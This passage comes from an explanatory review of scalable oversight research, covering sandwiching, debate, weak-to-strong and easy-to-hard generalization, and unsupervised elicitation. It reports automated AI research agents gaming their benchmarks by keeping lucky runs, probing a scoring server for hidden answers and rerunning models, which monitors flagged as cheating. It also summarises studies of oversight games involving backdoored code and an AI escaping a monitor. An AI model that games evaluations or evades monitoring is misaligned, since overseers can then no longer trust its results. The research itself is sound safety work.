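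Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that cross-examination was useless. But it fits a much simpler strategy, in which participants answer themselves if they know the answer and otherwise accept the model's. Recchia and colleagues suggest that this strategy may account for some of the gain on MMLU.

An invented example shows how much this strategy can raise scores. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest. Working alone, they score 55%, which is the 40% they know plus a quarter of the other 60%. The model gets 65% right, both on the questions the participant knows and on the others. If the participant accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know, they score 40% plus 65% of the remaining 60%, or 79%. The team beats the person by 24 points and the model by 14, without the person assessing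 any arguments.

More generally, if the person knows a share $k$ of the answers and the model's accuracy is $m$, then

$$\text{team accuracy} = k + (1-k)m, \qquad \text{gain over the model} = k(1-m).$$

| | $k$ | $m$ | Person alone | Team | Gain over the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 40% | 65% | 55% | 79% | 14 points |
| Better model, same questions | 40% | 95% | 55% | 97% | 2 points |
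| Better model, harder questions | 5% | 95% | 29% | 95.25% | 0.25 points |

If the model's mistakes are spread evenly, the person corrects a share $k$ of them, where $k$ is the share of questions they could have answered without the model. Scalable oversight is meant for questions on which $k$ is close to zero. There the strategy corrects almost nothing, yet the team still scores very well because its score is almost exactly the model's own. If the model gave wrong answers only where the person couldn't tell, the person would accept all of them, even with $k$ at 40%.

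The transcripts for QuALITY had no such pattern. Participants had no time to read the whole story, so they could seldom have known the answer already. Many asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it, or searched the story for a name the model had mentioned. This checking makes the QuALITY result better evidence for oversight than the MMLU one. It worked because participants had a text that contained the answer and that the model couldn't alter, but supervisors of a more advanced model may have no comparable source.

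### Checking GPT-4 with twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments. In the preliminary one, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. The model alone got 75% right. People who only chatted with it got 69%, which was significantly worse. Others, who also read arguments that a model had written for each option, got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

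The main experiment gave people more time and an independent source of information. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with few speakers. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, before giving a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research into its answer.

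The guidance did not help. Participants who received it got 73% of the questions right and the others got 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so someone who had accepted all its answers and done no research would have scored slightly higher than either group.

On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One participant wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, people's tendency to seek and favour information that supports what they already believe.

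That may well be right, but the experiment can't separate bias from lack of skill. Both groups saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so the results don't show what people would have concluded without seeing it first. Becoming more confident after finding no errors can also be reasonable. Suppose a person's research would expose one wrong answer in five and never cast doubt on a right one. If they find nothing wrong with an answer from a model that is right 75% of the time, their confidence in that answer should rise from 75% to about 79%. The research was also somewhat informative, since participants moved less strongly towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

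Recchia and colleagues tested two simple forms of help for non-experts answering two-choice questions, and they write that their null results are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. They did not test more elaborate methods such as debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers over several turns. They designed the main experiment to detect an improvement of about four questions in 48. Participants' scores varied so little that even an improvement of two points looks unlikely for these questions, though 48 questions in four subjects is a narrow basis for conclusions about other questions.

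The quality of the guidance also matters. Experts judged only 39% of the questions GPT-4 had suggested for the 12 problems it got wrong likely to lead a novice towards the right answer. A better model might write better questions. In the previous section, a tool that failed on planted features seemed unlikely to do better on a real network. A failed sandwiching experiment is less conclusive, because the supervisor's assistant improves along with the model being supervised. Whether the assistant improves fast enough is unknown, and a more capable model could also use its assistance to mislead.

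### Why the model should sometimes argue for the wrong answer

When a model tries to be right and usually is, a person can score well just by trusting it, so a good team score doesn't show whether the person is overseeing the model. Researchers can separate trust from oversight with a setup called consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer to a two-choice question and a coin toss decides whether that answer is the right one. A person who always trusts the model then scores 50% on average, the same as guessing. To do better, they have to tell good arguments from bad ones or already know the answer.

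Scalable oversight is supposed to address the danger that a model with goals of its own may argue well for a false answer. Tests contain few such arguments when the model is doing its best to help. Debate comes closer to this danger because one of the two debaters always has to defend the wrong side. Bowman and colleagues consider debate a particularly good fit for sandwiching because even a normally helpful model will then try to mislead.

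But the coin toss removes another difficulty, which is that people who supervise a real model will often know it is nearly always right, and this makes it harder to stay alert for errors. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods with open consultancy as well, in which the model argues for the answer it chose. Debate has beaten consultancy in experiments where the consultant argued for the right answer half the time, but Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any method helped human judges do better than open consultancy with a leading model.

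The coin toss shows whether a person can resist a bad argument, while open consultancy shows whether the method is any better than trusting the model. In either kind of test, researchers can learn more by reporting separate scores for cases where the model argues for the right answer and cases where it argues for the wrong one. A person who accepts every argument scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. In the main experiment, overall accuracy depended mostly on the 36 questions that GPT-4 got right, but only the 12 it got wrong tested supervision.

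### Finding the actual mistake

A supervisor can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Someone who distrusts long calculations will catch some errors, but this habit won't help when the mistake is in a short calculation. To find out whether supervisors identify real mistakes, researchers need to know where the mistakes are.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding, and a mixture of law, surgery and Lojban. Most contain long solutions, with expert notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones. For 191 difficult science questions, specialists checked deliberately deceptive solutions and rewrote many of them, aiming for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. Researchers can use these solutions in a sandwiching experiment without training a model to deceive.

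Five language models tried to classify solutions as correct or flawed and to identify the error in each flawed one. Some models that were about equally good at classifying solutions differed considerably at identifying errors. On the science questions, GPT-4o distinguished correct from flawed solutions about as well as the best models, but it was much worse at finding the error. A supervisor who relied on its explanations could have correctly rejected flawed solutions but misunderstood what was wrong with them.

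Correct conclusions were often supported by bad reasoning. In the coding dataset, GPT-4 wrote arguments about whether programs worked, and programmers found problems in about half of the arguments that reached the correct verdict. Marking only the verdicts would have counted all of these as successes.

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are still partly artificial, and a model trying to evade detection might make different ones. They also relied on a language model's unvalidated judgment of whether an explanation matched the expert's.

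### When the experts disagree with the answer key

In the medical dataset, the experts often disagreed with the answer key. Recchia and colleagues chose 319 exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly according to the key. Two clinicians worked on each question, typically for about half an hour. On 97 of the questions, neither chose the key's answer. The questions may have been too hard, British and American practice may differ, or the key may have been wrong. Choosing questions on which a good model disagrees with the key also raises the share of questions where the key is wrong.

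Partway through, the clinicians learned that GPT-4 had done badly on these questions. One clinician, who had worked on all of them, agreed with the model 69% of the time before learning this and 58% afterwards, while their agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the later questions were different and the other clinicians as a group showed no such change. But it suggests that even an expert's marks may depend on how much the expert trusts the model. Experts who mark a sandwiching experiment should ideally not know which answers came from the model.

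### Where a sandwich can still be made

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, and such experts exist in fewer and fewer subjects. By March 2025, the best models already matched or exceeded conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the FindTheFlaws data. Lojban was the only part where every model was clearly worse than the experts at both classifying statements and explaining errors. Models have improved a lot since then, and a method that works on Lojban grammar may not work on anything a developer needs to supervise.

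Researchers can instead keep the layers apart by restricting the supervisors, as Bowman and colleagues did with the five-minute limit. The markers then need only more time or information than the supervisors, not more skill. Researchers can also use an older model as the middle layer, or replace the supervisors with a weaker model. Each of these methods keeps the answer key but makes the test less like the target setting.

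In medicine, Cotra's own example, an AI system has outscored ordinary experts. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a test of MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases, while physicians with textbooks and online references scored 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians worked individually, and the test did not include teams of specialists, who might have done much better.

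These physicians could still be the supervisors in a sandwiching experiment, but their opinions would be a poor standard for marking the results. Doctors who miss nearly two thirds of the diagnoses would presumably also reject some correct ones, even though recognising a correct diagnosis is easier than finding it. The marks have to rest on evidence that doesn't require the markers to be cleverer than the system, such as a biopsy or an operation that later settled the question. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, partly meets this requirement. Its complex cases come from published case conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital, where the discussion usually ends with a pathologist's findings, and an automated judge compares each proposed diagnosis with the recorded one. The other cases come from hospital records, where the diagnosis may be only the treating doctors' own conclusion,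 although they saw the patient in person.

Nobody supervised MAI-DxO in this study, so it didn't test oversight. It could if doctors reviewed the system's reasoning on the complex cases before seeing the recorded diagnosis. The system got roughly 50 of these cases wrong, and researchers could count how many of those mistakes the doctors caught and how many correct diagnoses they rejected.

Such a test could use only cases that somebody eventually solved. It would leave out patients whose illness nobody ever identified, for whom a doctor would most need to know whether to believe the system. The medical advice in Cotra's example also includes more than diagnosis. A biopsy that confirms a slow-growing cancer doesn't show whether an operation is worth the risk to that patient.

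## Can a weaker AI model stand in for the human supervisor?

Sandwiching experiments are slow because they need human supervisors, and they get harder to set up as models overtake the experts. Researchers can avoid both problems by having a small language model supervise a larger one. They can then choose the gap in capability between the two models, repeat the experiment cheaply and use any dataset with correct answers. But a small model makes different mistakes from a person, so the results may not apply to human supervisors.

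### Supervisor, student and ceiling

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this design at OpenAI. They were worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the answers they rate highly. It stops working well once people can't tell good answers from bad ones. To simulate that situation, they took tasks with known answers and did the following:

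1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label a new set of questions, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune a large model on those labels. This is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. This is the strong ceiling, which is meant to show the best the large model can do on the task.
5. Score all three on held-out labels, which are correct answers kept back for scoring.

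The large model has already learned a lot from pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text. The hope is that the supervisor's labels only need to indicate which task to do, and that the model will then do it better than the supervisor can.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how far this hope is fulfilled:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

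Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling 85%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 25 points, so the PGR is 0.6. The PGR is 1 if the student matches the ceiling and 0 if it copies its supervisor perfectly. A perfect copy corresponds to the human simulator in the SmartVault example, which answers what a person would have concluded. PGR is unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If the ceiling were 64%, an error of one percentage point in the student's score would change the PGR by 0.25.

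### What the first experiments recovered

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Their tasks were 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot answers people will prefer).

| Task | PGR with simple fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence term, which raised it from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at the widest gap |
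| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Intermediate models between supervisor and student |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the answers, which added roughly 0.1 to 0.2 |

The confidence term in the training objective gives the student credit for confident predictions even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. No method worked on all three tasks, and Burns and colleagues presented their methods as proofs of concept. Results were worst on reward modelling, although it is the task closest to how developers train models to behave well.

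EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the language experiments with openly available models. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve, so the basic effect seems robust. The evidence for the proposed improvements was weaker. Adding a confidence term beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which could be chance, and variants that used probes or relabelled data mostly performed the same or worse. The models were fairly small, and Burns and colleagues had found that the confidence term helps mainly when the gap between student and supervisor is large.

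A weak supervisor can also criticise answers instead of labelling them. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. This improved the strong model, presumably because pointing out a problem is often easier than giving the right answer. The method requires criticism that doesn't mislead the strong model.

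### Why a student can beat its supervisor

When a question has two possible answers and the student and supervisor disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the questions, and the student is right on a share $q$ of those disagreements, then

$$\text{student} - \text{weak} = d\,(2q-1).$$

In the example above, the student might disagree with its supervisor on 25% of the questions and be right on four fifths of these, which gives the 15-point gain. If it were right on only one fifth, its accuracy would fall from 60% to 45%. A developer in the target setting can measure $d$ by comparing the two sets of answers, but can't measure $q$ without knowing which answers are correct. The developer may therefore be unable to tell whether a student is more or less accurate than its supervisor.

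Two papers offer ideas about when $q$ will be high. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after learning from a supervisor with only 70%, and looks for the explanation in knowledge that only one of the two models has. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) looks at the data instead. Some examples contain both an easy pattern, which either model can use, and a hard pattern, which only the strong model can use. Suppose a supervisor can recognise a negative film review only by words like "terrible". Some of the reviews it labels correctly will also be sarcastic. The student can learn from these that sarcasm goes with a negative review, and then recognise sarcastic reviews as negative even when they contain no such word. In the experiments, the student tended to do better when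 there were more of these overlapping examples.

For the transfer assumption to hold, some of the dangers people can recognise must also contain the signs that only a superhuman model can recognise. Clumsy tampering with the SmartVault's camera might leave the same trace in the system's computations as expert tampering. If it doesn't, labels for clumsy tampering can't teach the model to report expert tampering.

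### Two reasons the test may be too easy

Burns and colleagues describe two ways their experiments differ from people supervising a superhuman model. The first is that people's errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it is likely to become very good at predicting what people will think, even when they are wrong. It gets much less training in predicting the mistakes of a small language model.

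The student still imitated the supervisor to some extent. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to copy the supervisor's errors. On the language datasets, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, but this may only be because a small model's errors are unfamiliar to a large one, which wouldn't help with human errors.

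The second difference is that the pretraining data already contain human answers to many of the test questions or similar ones. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well after seeing five correctly answered examples as after full fine-tuning, so the knowledge was easy to bring out. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may not resemble anything people have written. Burns and colleagues began to address this problem with image models. Their student had learned from unlabeled pictures, yet it did much better than AlexNet, the older image classifier that supervised it.

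Both differences probably make the results too optimistic, so a high PGR on a language dataset is modest evidence about superhuman models. The poor result on reward modelling is more worrying, because the student failed despite these advantages. But that result comes from particular training methods, and someone may find better ones.

The supervisors had also learned from correct answers to the same kind of question they later labelled, an advantage that people may lack. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage by training the supervisor on ordinary photographs and then having it label photographs with one of 19 kinds of corruption. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19. They got better results by using several supervisors and letting the student learn how much weight to give each one, but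 people who all find a subject unfamiliar may make the same mistakes.

### How much the size of the gap matters

If weak supervision works only across small capability gaps, developers might handle a large gap in several steps, with each model supervising a slightly stronger one. Burns and colleagues tried this with two intermediate models. It helped considerably in chess, where the PGR had fallen as students grew stronger, but only slightly on the language datasets and not at all on reward modelling.

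Their students were not trying to deceive anyone. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied an adversarial version, in which one model tries to get something past another. They used four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer.
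- In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a hidden fault in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping, and a third model narrates the story and decides the outcome.

Engels and colleagues rated the models with Elo scores, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points below its opponent should win about 9% of the time. Each model had a general score, based on people's comparisons of chatbot answers, and separate scores for overseeing and for evading oversight in each game. The researchers fitted lines relating the game scores to the general scores, then estimated how often a supervisor would succeed against a model 400 general points stronger. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

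A judge in Debate would get 50% by tossing a coin, so its much higher figure isn't directly comparable with the others. The estimates assume the best possible number of intermediate steps. Every step has to succeed, so the chances at each step are multiplied together, and small steps help only if the supervisor starts with an advantage.

Suppose general ability helps both sides equally, and a supervisor has a 400-point advantage in the game against a model of its own general ability. Against a model 400 points stronger, the supervisor has no advantage and succeeds half the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the overall success rate falls to 52%. If the supervisor starts with no advantage, one 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time, and two 200-point steps both succeed 6%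 of the time.

The exact percentages don't deserve much trust. The models were acting as deceivers only because a prompt told them to, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other in ways their calculation ignores. The finding that the effect of greater ability varies with the task is more useful. In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters had no more success at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote a working backdoor. A result from one game may therefore be a poor guide to another, even when the gap in ability is the same. Ability also isn't the only thing that limits a supervisor. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found no clear relation between nine models' capability and their shortfall as monitors, although a sample that small could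 reveal only a large effect.

### Errors in the supervisor's blind spots

PGR measures how many errors the student makes but not where they fall, and a supervisor is more likely to catch some errors than others. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the strong model was confidently wrong and the weak model was unsure. Their main analysis defined these as cases where the strong model's confidence in the correct answer was below 25% and the weak model's was between 25% and 75%.

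Osooli and colleagues trained weak and strong models in four ways on two datasets of human preferences about chatbot answers. These blind-spot errors made up 0.2% to 16% of the strong model's errors in seven of the eight combinations, and 46% in the other. The share was higher where the strong model's confidence varied more (rank correlation 0.93, or 0.89 without the 46% case). The researchers suggest using this variation as an early warning, but they consider the evidence exploratory because it comes from only eight combinations. They measured confidence relative to the answer that people had preferred, so the signal, as tested, still depended on labels.

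They call these errors "blind-spot deception", but the name is misleading because a model can be confidently wrong without trying to deceive anyone, and the measure doesn't detect intent. The measure also leaves out errors that the strong model shares with a confident supervisor. These errors may be more dangerous, because an unsure supervisor has a reason to ask for help.

The supervisor's training affected where the blind spots lay. A supervisor trained by reinforcement learning led to the most blind-spot errors on one dataset, while one trained to imitate the preferred answers led to the most on the other. If training the same small model in two ways can produce different blind spots, there is little reason to expect a small model's blind spots to match a person's.

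### Nine agents and one score

A weak-to-strong experiment needs no people and produces a single number, so it's easy to automate. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer, much like the reward modelling that had gone badly in 2023.

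Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then worked in parallel, each with a different vague starting direction and a shared forum for their findings. They proposed methods, trained models and sent predictions to a server, which held the correct answers and returned the PGR. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

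Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code, where the student had to judge whether solutions were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still about double the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's judgments before training, and these were much poorer for code.

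A trial at production scale was less successful. The researchers took a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models and used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 on a dataset of preferences for helpful answers. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

The method estimates how often the supervisor is wrong in different kinds of cases. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, it gives more weight to the strong model's own preference between the two responses. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew because they made it choose between A and B immediately, without reasoning first. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it. They also offer a broader explanation, that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents used to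 develop them.

The 0.97 is a real achievement, but on only one pair of models and one task. The mathematics result is good evidence that the best method is more than a trick. It is unclear whether any of the methods works on a large model. Wen and colleagues tried only one of them on a large model, and it wasn't the best one.

### Taking the same test until it is passed

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some exploited patterns in the data that happened to go with correct answers. Others exploited the scoring, for example by keeping lucky runs or using the server's replies to learn about the hidden answers. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. But nobody on the team had predicted the exploits, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the old ones. Limiting submissions helped only when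 the limit was very strict, at about ten.

Repeated testing can inflate the best score even when everyone is honest. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and a researcher tests each on 1,000 fresh questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the highest score will, on average, be about 2.6 standard errors, or 4 points, above the true value. With the 25-point gap from the earlier example, luck alone adds 0.16 to the best PGR. Reusing the same questions usually reduces this effect, because the scores of similar methods then tend to be too high or too low together. But it also lets a researcher adapt the next method to the last score, so the methods gradually come to fit those particular questions.

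A test used this way has become a validation set, and because it guides a method's development, it can't also provide an independent check on that method. Wen and colleagues say this of their own test set. Including unfamiliar kinds of questions didn't solve the problem, because some of the shortcuts worked on those too. The same thing happens more slowly when people do the research. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against the correct answers many times, but they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks aside until the end. How strong the evidence from a pass is therefore depends on how many attempts came before it and what the developers learned from each one, information that is rarely published with the score.

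Chen, Wen and Kirchner took more precautions in a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents tried to reduce ten faults in small models, such as deception and flattery, and had to improve results on several benchmarks at once. The researchers chose among the leading methods using another benchmark that the agents never saw. They also tested the chosen methods in automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and these results played no part in the choice. For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over.

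Even with these precautions, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a higher score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39, a rerun of this kind, reached the top three for its fault.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training examples for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its training for good behaviour. The two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that combines many tests. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 used the audit's scores to guide its attempts, so the 65% is its best result on the measure it was trying to improve. The trial shows that a slightly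 weaker model can improve a stronger one when a separate audit scores the results, but Sonnet 5 never had to judge for itself whether Opus 4.8 was behaving well.

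## Does success on easy questions carry over to hard ones?

In weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor labels hard questions and gets many of them wrong. People could instead label only the questions they are sure about, train a model on those, and hope that it also does well on questions they can't answer. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. To test it, they divide a dataset with known answers by difficulty. They train a model, or choose a method, using only the easy questions and their answers, then score it on the hard questions with held-out labels.

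### From third grade to college

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested language models on hard questions after giving them easy examples with answers, hard examples with answers, or no examples. They compared the three results using the supervision gap recovered, or SGR, a counterpart of the PGR:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

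Each term is the model's accuracy on the hard questions after seeing that kind of example. If the model gets 50% right with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the SGR is 80%. With the easy examples, it still gets 42% of the hard questions wrong. So a high SGR means that easy examples are nearly as useful as hard ones, but the model's answers may still be unreliable.

With Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the SGR was usually between 70% and 100% on science questions, trivia and mathematical word problems. Ten examples in the prompt were often enough. Ten school science questions can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge that the model already has. The SGR still fell when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, compared with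 57% for third-grade examples.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained models both to write solutions and to evaluate them. They used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty, and gave the models answers only for levels 1 to 3. Using the trained evaluator to weight the votes among many attempted solutions gave better results than a simple majority vote, especially on levels 4 and 5. The ability to judge solutions may therefore carry over to harder problems better than the ability to write them.

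Sun and colleagues also used an evaluator to train a small model by reinforcement learning. The small model solved 34.0% of the test problems, slightly more than the 33.0% solved by an earlier model trained on all five difficulty levels. But most of its improvement was on easy problems. Its score rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5, or about three more problems out of roughly 260.

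### Hard for people and hard for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, obtained much less encouraging results. They measured difficulty from the past answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

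Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Kordi and colleagues estimated both from the record of right and wrong answers, then divided each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels. They fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. The models improved mainly on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and some models ended up worse than before training.

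The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Hase and colleagues compared easy training examples with hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. Kordi and colleagues also started with models that had been trained to follow instructions, so fine-tuning probably had less knowledge left to draw out and more to damage.

The studies also defined "hard" differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues found that, on most datasets, such measures had little or no positive correlation with difficulty for models. So questions that are hard for people can include many that are easy for a model.

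A safety tool lacks labels for the questions that are hard for people. If the model already has the information to answer such a question, a few labels on easy questions might be enough to get it to report the answer, and Hase and colleagues' results are the better guide. If the question is hard for the model too, Kordi and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. In the target setting, a developer may not know which case applies.

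### Looking for truth without labels

Unsupervised elicitation tries to get a model's best answers without outside labels. It would avoid generalizing from easy questions to hard ones, because researchers can apply it directly to the hard questions. But they still need some property that distinguishes true answers from false ones.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

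1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two would be the word itself.
4. Train a probe that gives the versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, by minimising the average of

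$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 50% to both versions every time, so the second term rewards confidence. The total is zero only when one version gets a probability of 1 and the other gets 0.

Truth fits this pattern, but so do other properties. If a professor has an opinion on every question, a probe that detects whether the professor would agree can also reach zero. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once step 3 has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most salient feature (the one that stands out most in the model's activations) need not be knowledge. The objective also stays the same if the probe swaps true and false. Researchers often report whichever direction scores better, but they need some labels to identify it.

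### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. It searches for a set of labels that make sense together according to the model. For a labelled dataset $D$, the score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all the other labelled examples})-I(D).$$

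The sum measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ for question $x_i$ after seeing the others, $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. If the examples are solutions to mathematics problems and the labels follow correctness, the model can use that pattern to predict a missing label, which it can't do when the labels are random. Labeling every solution correct would also make the labels easy to predict, but it would create a contradiction whenever two solutions to the same problem gave different answers.

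The search typically starts with eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely, fixes any contradictions and checks the score. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it avoid settling on a poor set of labels. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

These are the percentages of correct answers on three tasks:

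| Task | ICM | CCS | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 67.0 | 78.1, with correct labels |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 63.0 | 92.0, with correct labels |
| Choosing the better chatbot response (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 53.0 | 65.5, with one person's label per example |

Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about the same as an assistant trained using human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code. These scores came from another Anthropic model's learned preferences, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with known answers.

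They then designed a task that ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and decided that the sun poem was always better. The prompt asked which poem was better but didn't mention this rule. ICM did no better than chance, because ordinary ideas of good poetry don't favour poems that mention the sun. The researchers could see the failure because they had invented the rule and knew the right answers. Without those answers, they would have had labels that were coherent according to the model, and no sign that the labels reflected some other idea of quality.

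### How far random labels go

A follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, gives reason to doubt that ICM's elaborate search explains its high scores. Just putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. The examples probably helped by showing the model what kind of task it was doing. This null test makes a high score less impressive, as the random directions did in the tests of sparse autoencoders. A simple method that removed contradictions from the model's answers and then used those answers as new examples recovered 83% to 100% of the gap.

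Shrivastava and colleagues also found that answers had leaked into the TruthfulQA test. The rule for contradictions required answers to the same question to share a label whenever their correct labels matched. For example, the dataset marks London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as wrong answers to a question about Europe's largest city that doesn't host a national government. Once a model labels one of them wrong, the rule makes it reject them all. The rule relies on the answer key, which nobody would have in the target setting.

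They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, nobody could have found the peak without correct labels.

### Three advantages of the usual datasets

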